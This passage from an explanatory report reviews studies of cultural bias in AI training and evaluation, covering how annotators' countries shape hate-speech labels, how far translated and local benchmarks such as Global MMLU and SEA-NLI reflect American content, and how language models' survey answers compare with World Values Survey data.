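In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined whose opinions the labels in two existing datasets matched. They chose 300 items from each, favouring contentious ones where they could. Social Chemistry labels everyday acts, such as telling a woman what to do, by how acceptable they are. Dynahate labels statements by whether they are hate speech. The researchers put the items on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves. Participants were unpaid, but saw how their answers compared with those of an AI system and of people with similar backgrounds. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had supplied 16,299 ratings.

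For each group of participants, Santy and colleagues averaged the ratings of each item and calculated the correlation (Pearson's r) between these averages and the original labels. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Constant differences don't affect the correlation, so a group that rated every act one point worse than the label would still score 1. The table uses the country where participants had lived longest to group them into cultural zones that political scientists developed from the World Values Survey.

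| Zone | Social Chemistry: ratings | Social Chemistry: r | Dynahate: ratings | Dynahate: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 4,025 | 0.70 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 154 | 0.47 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 54 | 0.38 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 387 | 0.40 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 183 | 0.32 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 116 | 0.34 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 139 | 0.36 |
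| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 234 | 0.39 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 65 | 0.39 |

People from English-speaking countries matched the labels best on both datasets. Native speakers of English also matched them better than others did (0.76 against 0.62 on Social Chemistry), and people with a college education matched them better than those who had not reached high school (0.74 against 0.56). Non-binary people matched them less well than men and women did. These results fit what the datasets' makers had reported about their annotators. Social Chemistry's were largely white, college-educated American women, and Dynahate's were mostly white, British and under 30.

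On Social Chemistry, however, the Confucian zone, which includes China and Japan, came far ahead of Protestant and Catholic Europe, so the division is not between Western and non-Western countries.

The order of the groups is also less certain than it looks in the table. Participants rated about 18 Social Chemistry items each, so the 281 Latin American ratings came from roughly 15 people. Each item received about one Latin American rating, compared with 28 from the English-speaking zone. A single rating keeps the individual quirks that largely cancel out in an average of 28, which lowers its correlation with anything else.

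By a rough calculation, group size could account for around two thirds of Latin America's shortfall. Agreement within the English-speaking zone was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so about half the variation in ratings came from the items and half from the individuals. With that much noise, a group with exactly the same opinions but only one rating per item would have scored about 0.55 instead of 0.76. This noise also makes the Confucian result more impressive, since it rests on fewer than two ratings per item.

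### The same posts in five countries

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) avoided unequal groups by collecting the same number of labels in every country. For their dataset, CREHate, five people in each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled each of 1,580 posts as hate speech or not, after reading a definition and examples. Each country's label was the one chosen by the majority of its five annotators. Of the posts, 980 came from an earlier, mainly American dataset. To find the other 600, the researchers asked residents of the four countries outside the United States for local terms of abuse, then searched for those terms on Reddit and under news videos on YouTube.

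The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Labels from any two countries matched on 78.8% on average, ranging from 83.7% for Australia and Britain to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. Agreement was lower on the newly collected posts than on the American ones, probably because more of them required local knowledge. One British comment containing "pikey", an insult for Travellers, was labelled hate speech in every country except Australia. The researchers examined 400 of the disputed posts and attributed most of the disagreements to ambiguity, especially sarcasm, or to annotators' own views on divisive subjects.

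The annotators' country also affects how well a model appears to perform. Labels from OpenAI's GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7%. A developer who checked the model only against American labels would have overestimated how well it worked in Singapore.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment, *D3CODE*, with 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions. They recruited at least 500 people in each region through an online survey panel and capped the shares of men, women and people under 30 at about 60% each. Each participant rated 40 English comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Half received a definition of extremely offensive language and half relied on their own. At least three people in each region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

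Comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. For example, a majority of raters found a remark about transgender athletes offensive in the Arab, Latin American, North American and Oceanian samples, but not in the Indian, Chinese-influenced, sub-Saharan African and Western European ones. North America and Western Europe were on opposite sides, so calling either verdict the Western one would be misleading. With as few as three raters in a region, one person could reverse its verdict on a comment.

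### How much of the disagreement follows country

Some of this disagreement would occur even if country made no difference, because two groups of five people will sometimes reach different majorities by chance. To measure how often, Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 labels, ignoring country, and repeated this 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, while two countries agreed on 78.8%. Grouping people by country therefore reduced agreement by only about two percentage points on average, but by seven for Singapore and South Africa.

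The researchers emphasise that the largest gaps are many standard deviations from the random average, which makes them very unlikely to be luck. But most of the disagreement between any two countries would have appeared between mixed groups anyway. Countries further apart on an index of cultural distance, a different one from Muthukrishna and colleagues', also tended to agree less (correlation −0.66). Five countries make only ten pairs, though, and each country appears in four of them, so one unusual sample could produce much of that pattern.

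The *D3CODE* figures are similar. Davani and colleagues divided the agreement among people in a region by their agreement with people elsewhere, so a ratio above 1 means that people agreed more within their region than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.00 for the Chinese-influenced region. However, agreement within regions was low, ranging from 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many comments that had divided earlier annotators.

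Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the eight datasets they had found, which include these three, to test whether culture matters once age, gender and ethnicity are taken into account. For datasets with graded ratings, their statistical model has this form:

rating = overall average + effects of age, gender and ethnicity + effect of cultural zone + the rater's own strictness + the item's severity + error

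Adding a term for cultural zone improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets, among them CREHate and D3CODE. The exceptions were NLPositionality, whose raters came overwhelmingly from one zone, and DIVE, a set of ratings of AI-generated images. Across the six, cultural zone explained an average of about 5.9% of the differences between raters that demographics did not explain. The share was 1.1% in CREHate, 4.8% in D3CODE and 18.5% in a dataset about stereotypes in generated images. Where an annotator comes from therefore affects safety ratings, but it only weakly predicts how any one person will rate.

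A small average effect can still change how particular items are labeled. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four quadrants by whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were culturally sensitive. One D3CODE comment reproached the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Of D3CODE's 485 sensitive items, 289 appeared unsafe only to raters from traditional, survival-focused countries, so a pool without those countries would have missed them.

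The 10% figure depends on a generous threshold. An item rated in only two quadrants can qualify if two of three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and none of the three in the other do, which will sometimes happen by chance. A stricter threshold that excludes such cases lowers the rate to about 3%. Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate, and the true share could also be higher, because most of the datasets had few or no raters from some quadrants.

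Large disagreements also occur within one country or language. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared people's toxicity ratings of content about their own community with outsiders' ratings of the same content. Outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members of those groups did. Dataset makers therefore can't correct for missing groups by assuming that outsiders always underestimate harm.

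In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated a model's answers from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness. Each of the 50 most disputed answers received both a 1 and a 5. One of these answers was about whether a man can marry two women at the same time, and the raters disagreed because they expected different depths of religious legal reasoning. In almost all 50 cases, raters at both extremes gave coherent reasons. If the dataset's makers had hired only one of these raters, that person's ratings would have looked like the Arab view.

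### Explanations other than culture

None of these experiments could assign people to a country at random, so the national samples also differ in other ways. Lee and colleagues recruited their Australian, British and South African annotators from the crowdwork site Prolific, the Americans from Mechanical Turk and the Singaporeans from the service Tictag. Singapore's labels were the most unusual, and nobody can tell from the data how much of this was due to the country and how much to Tictag. The recruitment site does not explain all the differences, because South African and British labels also diverged, although both groups came from Prolific.

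Age could also explain some of the differences. Even with Davani and colleagues' limits, 60% of the sub-Saharan African sample was between 18 and 30, compared with 31% of the Oceanian one. Saakyan and colleagues' model adjusts for age, but it cannot adjust for characteristics that researchers did not record. Only *D3CODE* included a measure of social class, based on participants' own estimates of their status, and it did not record ethnicity.

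Comprehension is harder to assess. Participants in *D3CODE* could choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% for people in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region. The second group is unlikely to have understood American internet comments better, and may instead have been less willing to admit confusion or unaware that they had missed an allusion. Either way, some of their ratings were probably guesses, which would look like cultural differences in the results.

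Other features of the samples would make countries look more alike. *D3CODE* was open only to people who said they read and wrote English well, and participants in *NLPositionality* had to find an English-language research website and have time for it. In India or Egypt, both requirements favour people with more education and more contact with Western media. The experiments also exclude everyone who is offline. The gap between an American and an Egyptian survey participant may therefore be much smaller than the gap between most Americans and most Egyptians.

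The choice of texts also limits the results. Apart from the 600 posts that Lee and colleagues collected using local terms of abuse, the texts in these three experiments came mainly from English-language datasets built around American or British concerns. The experiments recorded what participants in Lagos and Jakarta thought of an American dispute about transgender athletes, but not what Americans thought of an argument from Lagos.

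## What benchmarks ask, and about whom

Translating a benchmark doesn't change what its questions are about or which answers count as correct. A question about American voters is still about American voters when translated into Yoruba, but a model's answer will count towards the results for Yoruba.

### American exam questions in 42 languages

Much multilingual testing starts from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to American history. Its makers compiled it from English-language sources in 2020, and others have since translated it many times, often by machine. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the original test's cultural setting remains after translation.

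Singh and colleagues asked 200 annotators, some paid professionals and others volunteers, to review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators decided whether answering each question required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. If it did, they chose the culture or region from a menu. At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. The researchers called questions with any of these labels "culturally sensitive" and the rest "culturally agnostic".

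One sensitive question asks which of four statements about voting behaviour in the United States is false. Another asks about the opportunity costs of a "Mom & Pop" business. The economics is the same everywhere, but the reader has to know the American phrase for a small family firm.

The annotators marked 792 questions, or 28%, as sensitive. Among the questions with a culture label, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4.0% South Asian, 3.1% East Asian, 2.7% Middle Eastern, 1.3% Latin American and 1.1% African culture. Almost three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. Among the questions with a region label, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe.

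The 28% figure covers questions that require knowledge of any culture or region, although Singh and colleagues describe it at one point as the share that requires knowledge of Western cultures. Their other figures imply that about 11% of the sample requires knowledge of Western culture and about 16% knowledge of North America or Europe, with some overlap. Sensitive questions make up 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of those in science, technology and mathematics. Every question in the subject Moral Scenarios is sensitive because the instructions refer to "moral standards in the US". The share in the full test may not be 28%, because MMLU's subjects differ in size and the sample took 50 questions from each.

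Singh and colleagues then produced better translations, and the test now exists in 42 languages including English. They started from Google Translate, hired professionals to correct four languages, recruited volunteers for 11 more and reused OpenAI's human translations for others, which left 16 languages with machine translation only. They improved the wording of the questions but, as they acknowledge in the 2025 version of the paper, added no new ones about other cultures. The label "culturally sensitive" can therefore mislead, because doing well on these questions in Swahili mostly requires knowledge about America.

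### How far the rankings move

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models current in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see whether the sensitive questions change which model looks best. In each language they ranked the models on the whole sample, then on each type of question separately. On the agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models changed rank, by a combined 3.7 places. On the sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, by a combined 7.3 places, or about half a place per model across all 14. Qwen2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, had some of the largest changes, falling three places in Chinese, French, German, Hindi and Spanish.

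Culture is only one possible reason for the difference. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them will almost automatically resemble the overall ranking. The sensitive set is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier. The two sets also cover different subjects. The humanities supply 56% of the sensitive questions, while science, technology and mathematics supply 3% of them and 45% of the agnostic questions. A model that is good at mathematics and poor at history would rank lower on the sensitive questions even if it knew every country's history equally badly. To isolate culture, researchers would have to compare results on, say, American and Indian history questions of the same difficulty, and MMLU has too few questions about India for that.

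Current models score so high that their rankings have little room to change. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* page reports results on a shorter version of Global-MMLU with equal numbers of culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 93.2% across all languages, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview (92.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (92.2%). The questions come from MMLU, although the page describes the test as covering diverse cultural contexts. A model that scores high in Yoruba probably understands the language, but it may still know little about Nigeria.

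### Place names, dates and spellings

Labelling every question by hand is slow, so other researchers count clues that software can find, such as the names of people, places and organisations. *Dataset Geography* (2021) introduced a method that links these named entities to countries and compares the result with where speakers of the language live. In the Swahili part of MasakhaNER, a dataset for recognising names in African languages, only about 17% of the entities were linked to the main Swahili-speaking countries, such as Tanzania and Kenya.

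That figure is low, though we shouldn't expect 100%, because Swahili speakers also read about foreign wars and football clubs. The method also misses anything without a proper name, so a passage about a Tanzanian wedding might add nothing to the count. Still, the result shows that a dataset's language can be a poor guide to its subject. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of the countries represented in language datasets, supports this on a larger scale. France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% of the French-language records that name a country, and the French-speaking countries of Africa share the rest with all other countries.

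The most recent audit, Nayeem and Rafiei's *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026), searched 11 English benchmarks for American and other conventions in spelling, dates, times and units of measurement. American forms made up most of the matches in all 11, from 62.4% in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. These percentages cover only the items where the software found a relevant form, which was 66% of items in MedQA but under 8% in TruthfulQA.

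Spelling accounts for part of the imbalance. When spelling is excluded, American forms are still the majority in eight benchmarks, but they fall to 22.5% in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, probably because science uses metric units. There is no agreed figure for how American an English-language test should be, just as there is none for spelling in training text.

A convention matters more when it affects the score. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers from DROP, a reading test, and rewrote them with a different spelling, date format or time format. DROP's official scorer, which requires an exact match, accepted all the originals but only a third of the rewritten answers. The experiment was small, so the true loss could be from about 36 to 92 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, which compares an answer with several reference answers, the same kind of change rarely affected whether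 an answer was marked correct. The problem does not arise in multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, where only the chosen option counts.

Nayeem and Rafiei also examined five collections of captioned images. The share of captions that mentioned a country correlated closely with its share of the world economy (0.78 on average) and less closely with its population. In one collection, the United States accounted for 20.0% of country mentions in English captions and 8.5% in a mixture of French, German, Spanish and Japanese captions. Even in this mixture, the world's ten largest economies received more than half of the mentions. As in web text, adding languages reduced the focus on America but not on rich countries.

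Benchmark documentation rarely helps a developer judge whether a test suits the people who will use a model. Although all 16 resources in the audit had checkable information about where their content came from, none had checkable information about which users or settings the scores were meant to represent.

### Tests that start from the place

Researchers can collect questions locally instead of translating an American test. INCLUDE does this for many languages, and similar benchmarks exist for China, Korea, Greece, India and the Arab world. According to *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), these benchmarks draw on local exams, institutions and other regional sources. But many questions on local exams don't require local knowledge. A physics question on a Korean exam, for example, could come from anywhere. To find questions that do require it, Zhang and colleagues had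 to shortlist candidates from these benchmarks and ask native speakers which ones qualified.

BLEnD covers everyday life rather than school subjects. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, a critique of cultural benchmarks, that it spans 16 regions and 13 languages. BLEnD's makers used templates, which let them ask parallel questions about different regions and compare the scores directly. Zhang and colleagues object that such questions may not reflect how local knowledge naturally comes up. A template also has to make sense in every region, so a custom found in only one may never appear in the test.

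*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) uses model-written items to test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One item pairs a sentence in which Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall with one in which he bought a bedding item. The correct answer is "contradiction", because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

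Annotators from eight Southeast Asian countries first removed unsuitable topics from a list taken from Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote sentence pairs in English and a language of each country, and 27 native speakers checked them, changing about 9% of the labels. The researchers kept only pairs that two simpler programs got wrong, assuming that anything these programs could solve needed no cultural knowledge. Only 2% of the pairs passed at the first attempt. These became the normal set of 1,443 items, and pairs that passed after rewriting became the hard set of 717.

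GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 90 out of 100 on the normal set. The table gives their scores on the hard set, which are based on a version of the F1 measure described earlier.

| Country (language) | GPT-5.4, local language | GPT-5.4, English | Gemini 3 Flash, local language | Gemini 3 Flash, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam (Vietnamese) | 90.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| Thailand (Thai) | 87.9 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 82.1 |
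| Indonesia (Indonesian) | 87.3 | 85.1 | 89.8 | 82.6 |
| Myanmar (Burmese) | 79.8 | 78.0 | 86.5 | 73.6 |
| Malaysia (Malay) | 71.9 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 68.5 |
| Philippines (Filipino) | 70.7 | 69.0 | 77.4 | 72.2 |
| Singapore (Tamil) | 68.6 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 66.1 |
| Cambodia (Khmer) | 61.2 | 61.2 | 72.8 | 48.5 |

Cambodia comes last on three of the four measures, but it has only 65 items across both sets. If about a third of them are hard, each hard item changes the hard-item score by four or five points. Singapore's results are more puzzling. It is rich, much of its public life is in English, and its survey answers are closer to American answers than British answers are, yet both models did far worse on its items than on Vietnam's, even in English. The annotators also gave Singapore's items the lowest rating for cultural relevance, 3.7 out of 5. Some of the differences between countries therefore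 probably come from the items rather than from what the models know.

Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing cultural knowledge, but their results only partly support this. They sorted the errors by whether a model failed an item only in English, only in the local language, or in both, and took failure in both as the sign of missing knowledge. This was the most common kind of error for 15 of the 17 models, but for 11 of them it made up less than half of all errors. A wrong or debatable label would also make a model fail in both languages. In a more direct test, the researchers gave the model Gemma 3 27B a short summary of the topic behind each item. Its score in the local languages rose by 2.8 points on the normal set but only 0.7 on the hard set. If missing facts were the main difficulty in the hard set, the summaries should have helped more there, unless they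 left out the facts that mattered.

The selection procedure may be partly responsible. It keeps only the pairs that a competent program gets wrong, which favours pairs that need local knowledge but also pairs whose official answer is doubtful. SEA-NLI has no Western items selected in the same way, so its scores can't show how much worse the models do on Southeast Asia than on the West.

### Culture as an answer key

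One SEA-NLI item concerns Thai Scout uniforms and a Sunday ordination ceremony. In their discussion, Chomphooyod and colleagues treat its two sentences as contradictory because people would very rarely wear the uniform to an ordination. But in the example's caption, they write that one sentence follows from the other because the uniforms have wider social and religious uses. The model they tested answered that the sentences were unrelated. They counted this as an error, although wearing the uniform to an ordination could be unusual without being impossible.

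AlKhamissi and colleagues think difficulties of this kind reflect a general problem with how benchmarks treat culture. They examined 20 hand-picked cultural benchmarks and sorted them by whether they treat culture as knowledge, shared preferences, something people do in particular situations, or a source of stereotypes. Most of the prominent benchmarks rely on the first two. Their makers write questions about foods, holidays or manners, or collect moral judgements, and fix one answer for each group. Anthropologists have largely abandoned this view of culture as a list of traits. They study how people use, adapt and argue over customs, so they consider a disagreement about whether a uniform suits a ceremony part of the culture.

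According to the critique, several design choices hide such disagreement. Six of the benchmarks equate cultures with countries, and six use a majority's moral judgement as the correct answer. Many also use a few annotators to represent a whole population. In SEA-NLI, which is not among the 20, a single annotator likewise checked all 331 Filipino items in the final round. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend working with social scientists and local communities, asking open-ended questions about realistic situations, and recording disagreements instead of settling them by vote.

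These recommendations have drawbacks. People have to judge each open-ended answer, and judges disagree too. If every community designs its own test, nobody can compare a model's performance in Thailand with its performance in Peru. A computer can put fixed questions to dozens of models and score the answers at almost no cost. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that surveys and fixed labels, which some benchmarks borrow from social science, remain attractive because they allow comparisons across populations and models. Their paper does not test whether a benchmark built the way they recommend would rank models differently.

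The objection is much stronger for questions about manners or morals than for questions of fact. Thai people agree that a Golden Pillow is a fruit, and a user who asks about one needs the right answer. But the annotation experiments found large disagreements within countries over what is offensive, so a single national answer to a moral or social question may be wrong for a large part of the population.

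### From a low score back to the training data

A model may do badly on questions about Nepal in Nepali because its training text contained too little about Nepal, or because it handles Nepali poorly, though it could answer the same questions in another language. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving about 80 models general and culture-specific questions, each asked in English and in one of 13 other languages.

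Simple percentages would not do, because one set of questions might be harder than the other. The researchers therefore used the Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

They estimated a separate ability for each model, type of question and language, and calculated three gaps:

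language gap = ability on general questions in the local language − ability on them in English

local gap = ability on cultural questions in the local language − ability on them in English

knowledge gap = local gap − language gap

The language gap averaged −0.79 and was never positive. A model with a 70% chance of answering a general question correctly in English would have about a 51% chance in a language with the average gap. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs, meaning that, after allowing for the models' weaker command of the local language, they did better on cultural questions in that language than in English. The table groups the languages by how much data exists for them, from least to most.

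| Languages | Language gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

Even without any adjustment, the strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually answered cultural questions better in the local language. In the Southeast Asian results, Gemini 3 Flash also scored higher in the local language than in English for all eight countries.

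Translation may have inflated the knowledge gap. Human or machine translators translated the general questions from English into the local languages, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local languages into English. If translating a question in either direction lowered a model's measured ability by *t*, the language gap would be too low by *t* and the local gap too high by *t*. This would add 2*t* to the knowledge gap even if the models had no real advantage in the local language. Zhang and colleagues assume that translation does not change a question's difficulty. They had native speakers discard poor translations of the cultural questions, which makes *t* smaller but not necessarily zero.

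The knowledge gap also doesn't measure how much a model knows about a place. A model that knew very little about Nepal could still have a positive gap if it answered slightly better in Nepali than in English. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor results in a local language often come from weak command of the language rather than missing knowledge. Their design supports the claim about language better than the claim about knowledge, because it compares two ways of asking for knowledge, not knowledge of different countries.

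The clearest result about training data is that the language gap was much smaller for languages with more text (correlation 0.84), while the knowledge gap showed no such trend. Chinese-made models had a knowledge gap of 1.44 in Chinese, compared with 0.74 for other models. Their developers may have used more Chinese pretraining text or done different post-training, and the scores are not enough to separate these explanations.

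Correct answers are better evidence about training data than wrong ones. If a model reliably gives the correct meaning of "Golden Pillow", it must have learned it from some text, although that text may have been in English or written by a foreigner. A wrong answer may mean that the fact was absent from the training data or too rare for the model to retain, but it may also result from a misread question or a doubtful answer key. Researchers can establish that the fact was absent only by searching the data.

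## Human surveys given to language models

The World Values Survey records how large national samples answered questions such as whether divorce is ever justifiable. These questions have no correct answer, so a model's responses cannot be marked against a benchmark's answer key. Researchers can instead put the same questions to a model and calculate which country's answers are closest to the model's.

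Researchers first turn each survey question into a prompt that lists the options and tells the model to reply with only a number, since a chatbot asked about abortion may otherwise discuss the issue without choosing an option. The prompt may ask for the answer of "an average human being" or of a person from a named country. The researchers then collect many answers by repeating one prompt or varying its wording. Repeating a prompt can produce different answers because models usually pick each word partly at random. Finally, the researchers calculate a distance between the model's answers and each country's.

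The way a study measures the distance between human and model answers can change its result. Suppose half the people in a country choose 1 on a four-point question and half choose 4, while a model chooses 2 half the time and 3 the other half. Both average 2.5, so a comparison of averages finds no difference. Some studies use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps the answers would have to move to turn one set into the other. Here every answer has to move one step out of a possible three, so the distance is one third of the maximum. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 cultural benchmarks and found that 97.1% ignore disagreement within a group and measure models only against its dominant views or customs.

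### A model among 65 nations

Atari, Xue and colleagues, in *Which Humans?* (2023), treated one of OpenAI's GPT models as an extra country in the World Values Survey. The survey had interviewed 94,278 people in 65 nations between 2017 and 2022, mostly face to face. They sampled 1,000 answers from the model to each question, roughly the size of a national sample, and kept 262 variables after cleaning the data. Grouping the countries by their answers placed the model closest to the United States and Uruguay, and next to a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away.

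For their main result, Atari and colleagues scored each nation's similarity to the model by correlating its average answers with the model's across all the variables. They then compared these scores with Muthukrishna and colleagues' cultural distances from the United States, which were available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was −0.70, so the model's answers tended to be less similar to those of nations culturally further from the United States.

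This result is partly expected, because the cultural distances also come from the World Values Survey, though from earlier rounds. Anyone who answers like an American will tend to resemble culturally distant nations less. The correlation confirms that the model's answers are close to American ones, but it is not independent evidence of a WEIRD skew. Measures from outside the survey are more informative. A country's similarity to the model correlated with its income per head (0.85), its score on the United Nations' Human Development Index (0.85) and the share of its people online (0.69).

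The model's answers were closest to those of Americans, but they weren't typical of Americans. When the researchers reduced the answers to 20 main dimensions, the model was an outlier on two of them.

Atari and colleagues also gave the model the triad task, in which participants see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two are most closely related. People in WEIRD societies are more likely than others to pair words by shared category (hair and beard) rather than by practical relationship (hair and shampoo). The researchers gave the model 20 triads 1,100 times and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. Its answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Nearly all the human participants had taken the test on a research website, yourmorals.org, so they may not represent their countries.

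In another task, the model listed ten ways "an average person" might complete a sentence beginning "I am". It mostly gave personal traits and activities. People in less WEIRD societies more often mention family ties and social roles. Most people in the world are not from WEIRD societies, so the model's answers describe the average person inaccurately.

### Ten questions and a map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) used far fewer questions but more models and countries. It compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with survey data from 107 countries and territories. The data came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study.

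Researchers have given language models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed to compare countries' values. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities, and the qualities children should learn. The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of minorities and support for gender equality. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular values. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the map shows how similar countries are and does not rank them.

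To draw the map, Tao and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of answers that capture the most variation. The two combinations that form the axes captured 39% of it, so most of the differences between respondents are not on the map. They placed each model using the same weights and calculated

distance = √((x<sub>model</sub> − x<sub>country</sub>)² + (y<sub>model</sub> − y<sub>country</sub>)²)

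where x and y are the positions on the two axes. They averaged each model's position over ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", except for GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could try more than one.

All five models were on the self-expression side, closest to English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Their positions varied much more on the scale from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and furthest from Jordan, Libya and Ghana.

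Tao and colleagues then tried "cultural prompting", asking each model to answer as an average human being "born in" and "living in" a particular country. The table gives results for GPT-4o, including the five places where naming the country increased the distance most.

| Country or territory | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
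| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |

Naming the country in the prompt reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and those of people in each place by about a third. It helped for 71% of the places with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo. But GPT-4o's default answers, given as an average human, happened to be close to Finland's, and asking it to answer as a Finn moved them much further away. A developer therefore can't assume that adding the user's country to a prompt will help that user, even when it improves the average.

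### Wealth and the West

Rich countries are more often Western and democratic, so a simple correlation can't show which of these traits a model's answers follow. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025), tried to separate them. They gave GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 questions about social values and compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories. They used the probability the model gave to each option, rather than sampling answers, and calculated the Wasserstein distance from the human answers. They chose this older model partly because newer ones, such as GPT-4, tended to put extreme probabilities on their answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports the related problem that post-training erases variation between cultures.

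Qi and colleagues scored each country on the five WEIRD traits and put all five into one regression, in which only income (−0.47) and being Western (−0.32) predicted a smaller distance. They conclude that wealth is the strongest predictor. However, their p-values imply a standard error of about 0.16 for each coefficient, so the 0.15 gap between the two could easily be due to chance. The result is better evidence that wealth has a separate role than that it matters more than being Western.

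Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern. They ranked countries by how closely a model's answers matched those of people living there, then compared this ranking with one for each WEIRD trait. For GPT-3.5, the rank correlation was 0.42 with democracy, 0.28 with being Western and 0.17 with income. They did not adjust each trait for the others, and they used more questions and a measure of distance that ignores the order of the options. Any of these choices could explain the disagreement. Wealth probably matters, since Atari and colleagues found a very strong link with income, but nobody has reliably ranked the five traits by importance.

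Even when Qi and colleagues asked the model to answer as a person from each country, its answers matched those from two groups of countries better than the rest. One group contained English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other contained the major East Asian societies and Russia. Web text shows a similar pattern, as Japanese has more pages per speaker than English. A researcher who used Japan or South Korea as the only non-Western comparison would miss the countries that models represent worst.

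Qi and colleagues also looked for a link to training data. A country's internet freedom rating statistically explained part of the skew, but the share of its people online did not. The researchers suggest that people more often write what they think where nobody censors them. This is weak evidence about training text, because freer countries also tend to be richer and more democratic, and the East Asian and Russian group did not have especially high internet freedom.

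### How much of a position is noise

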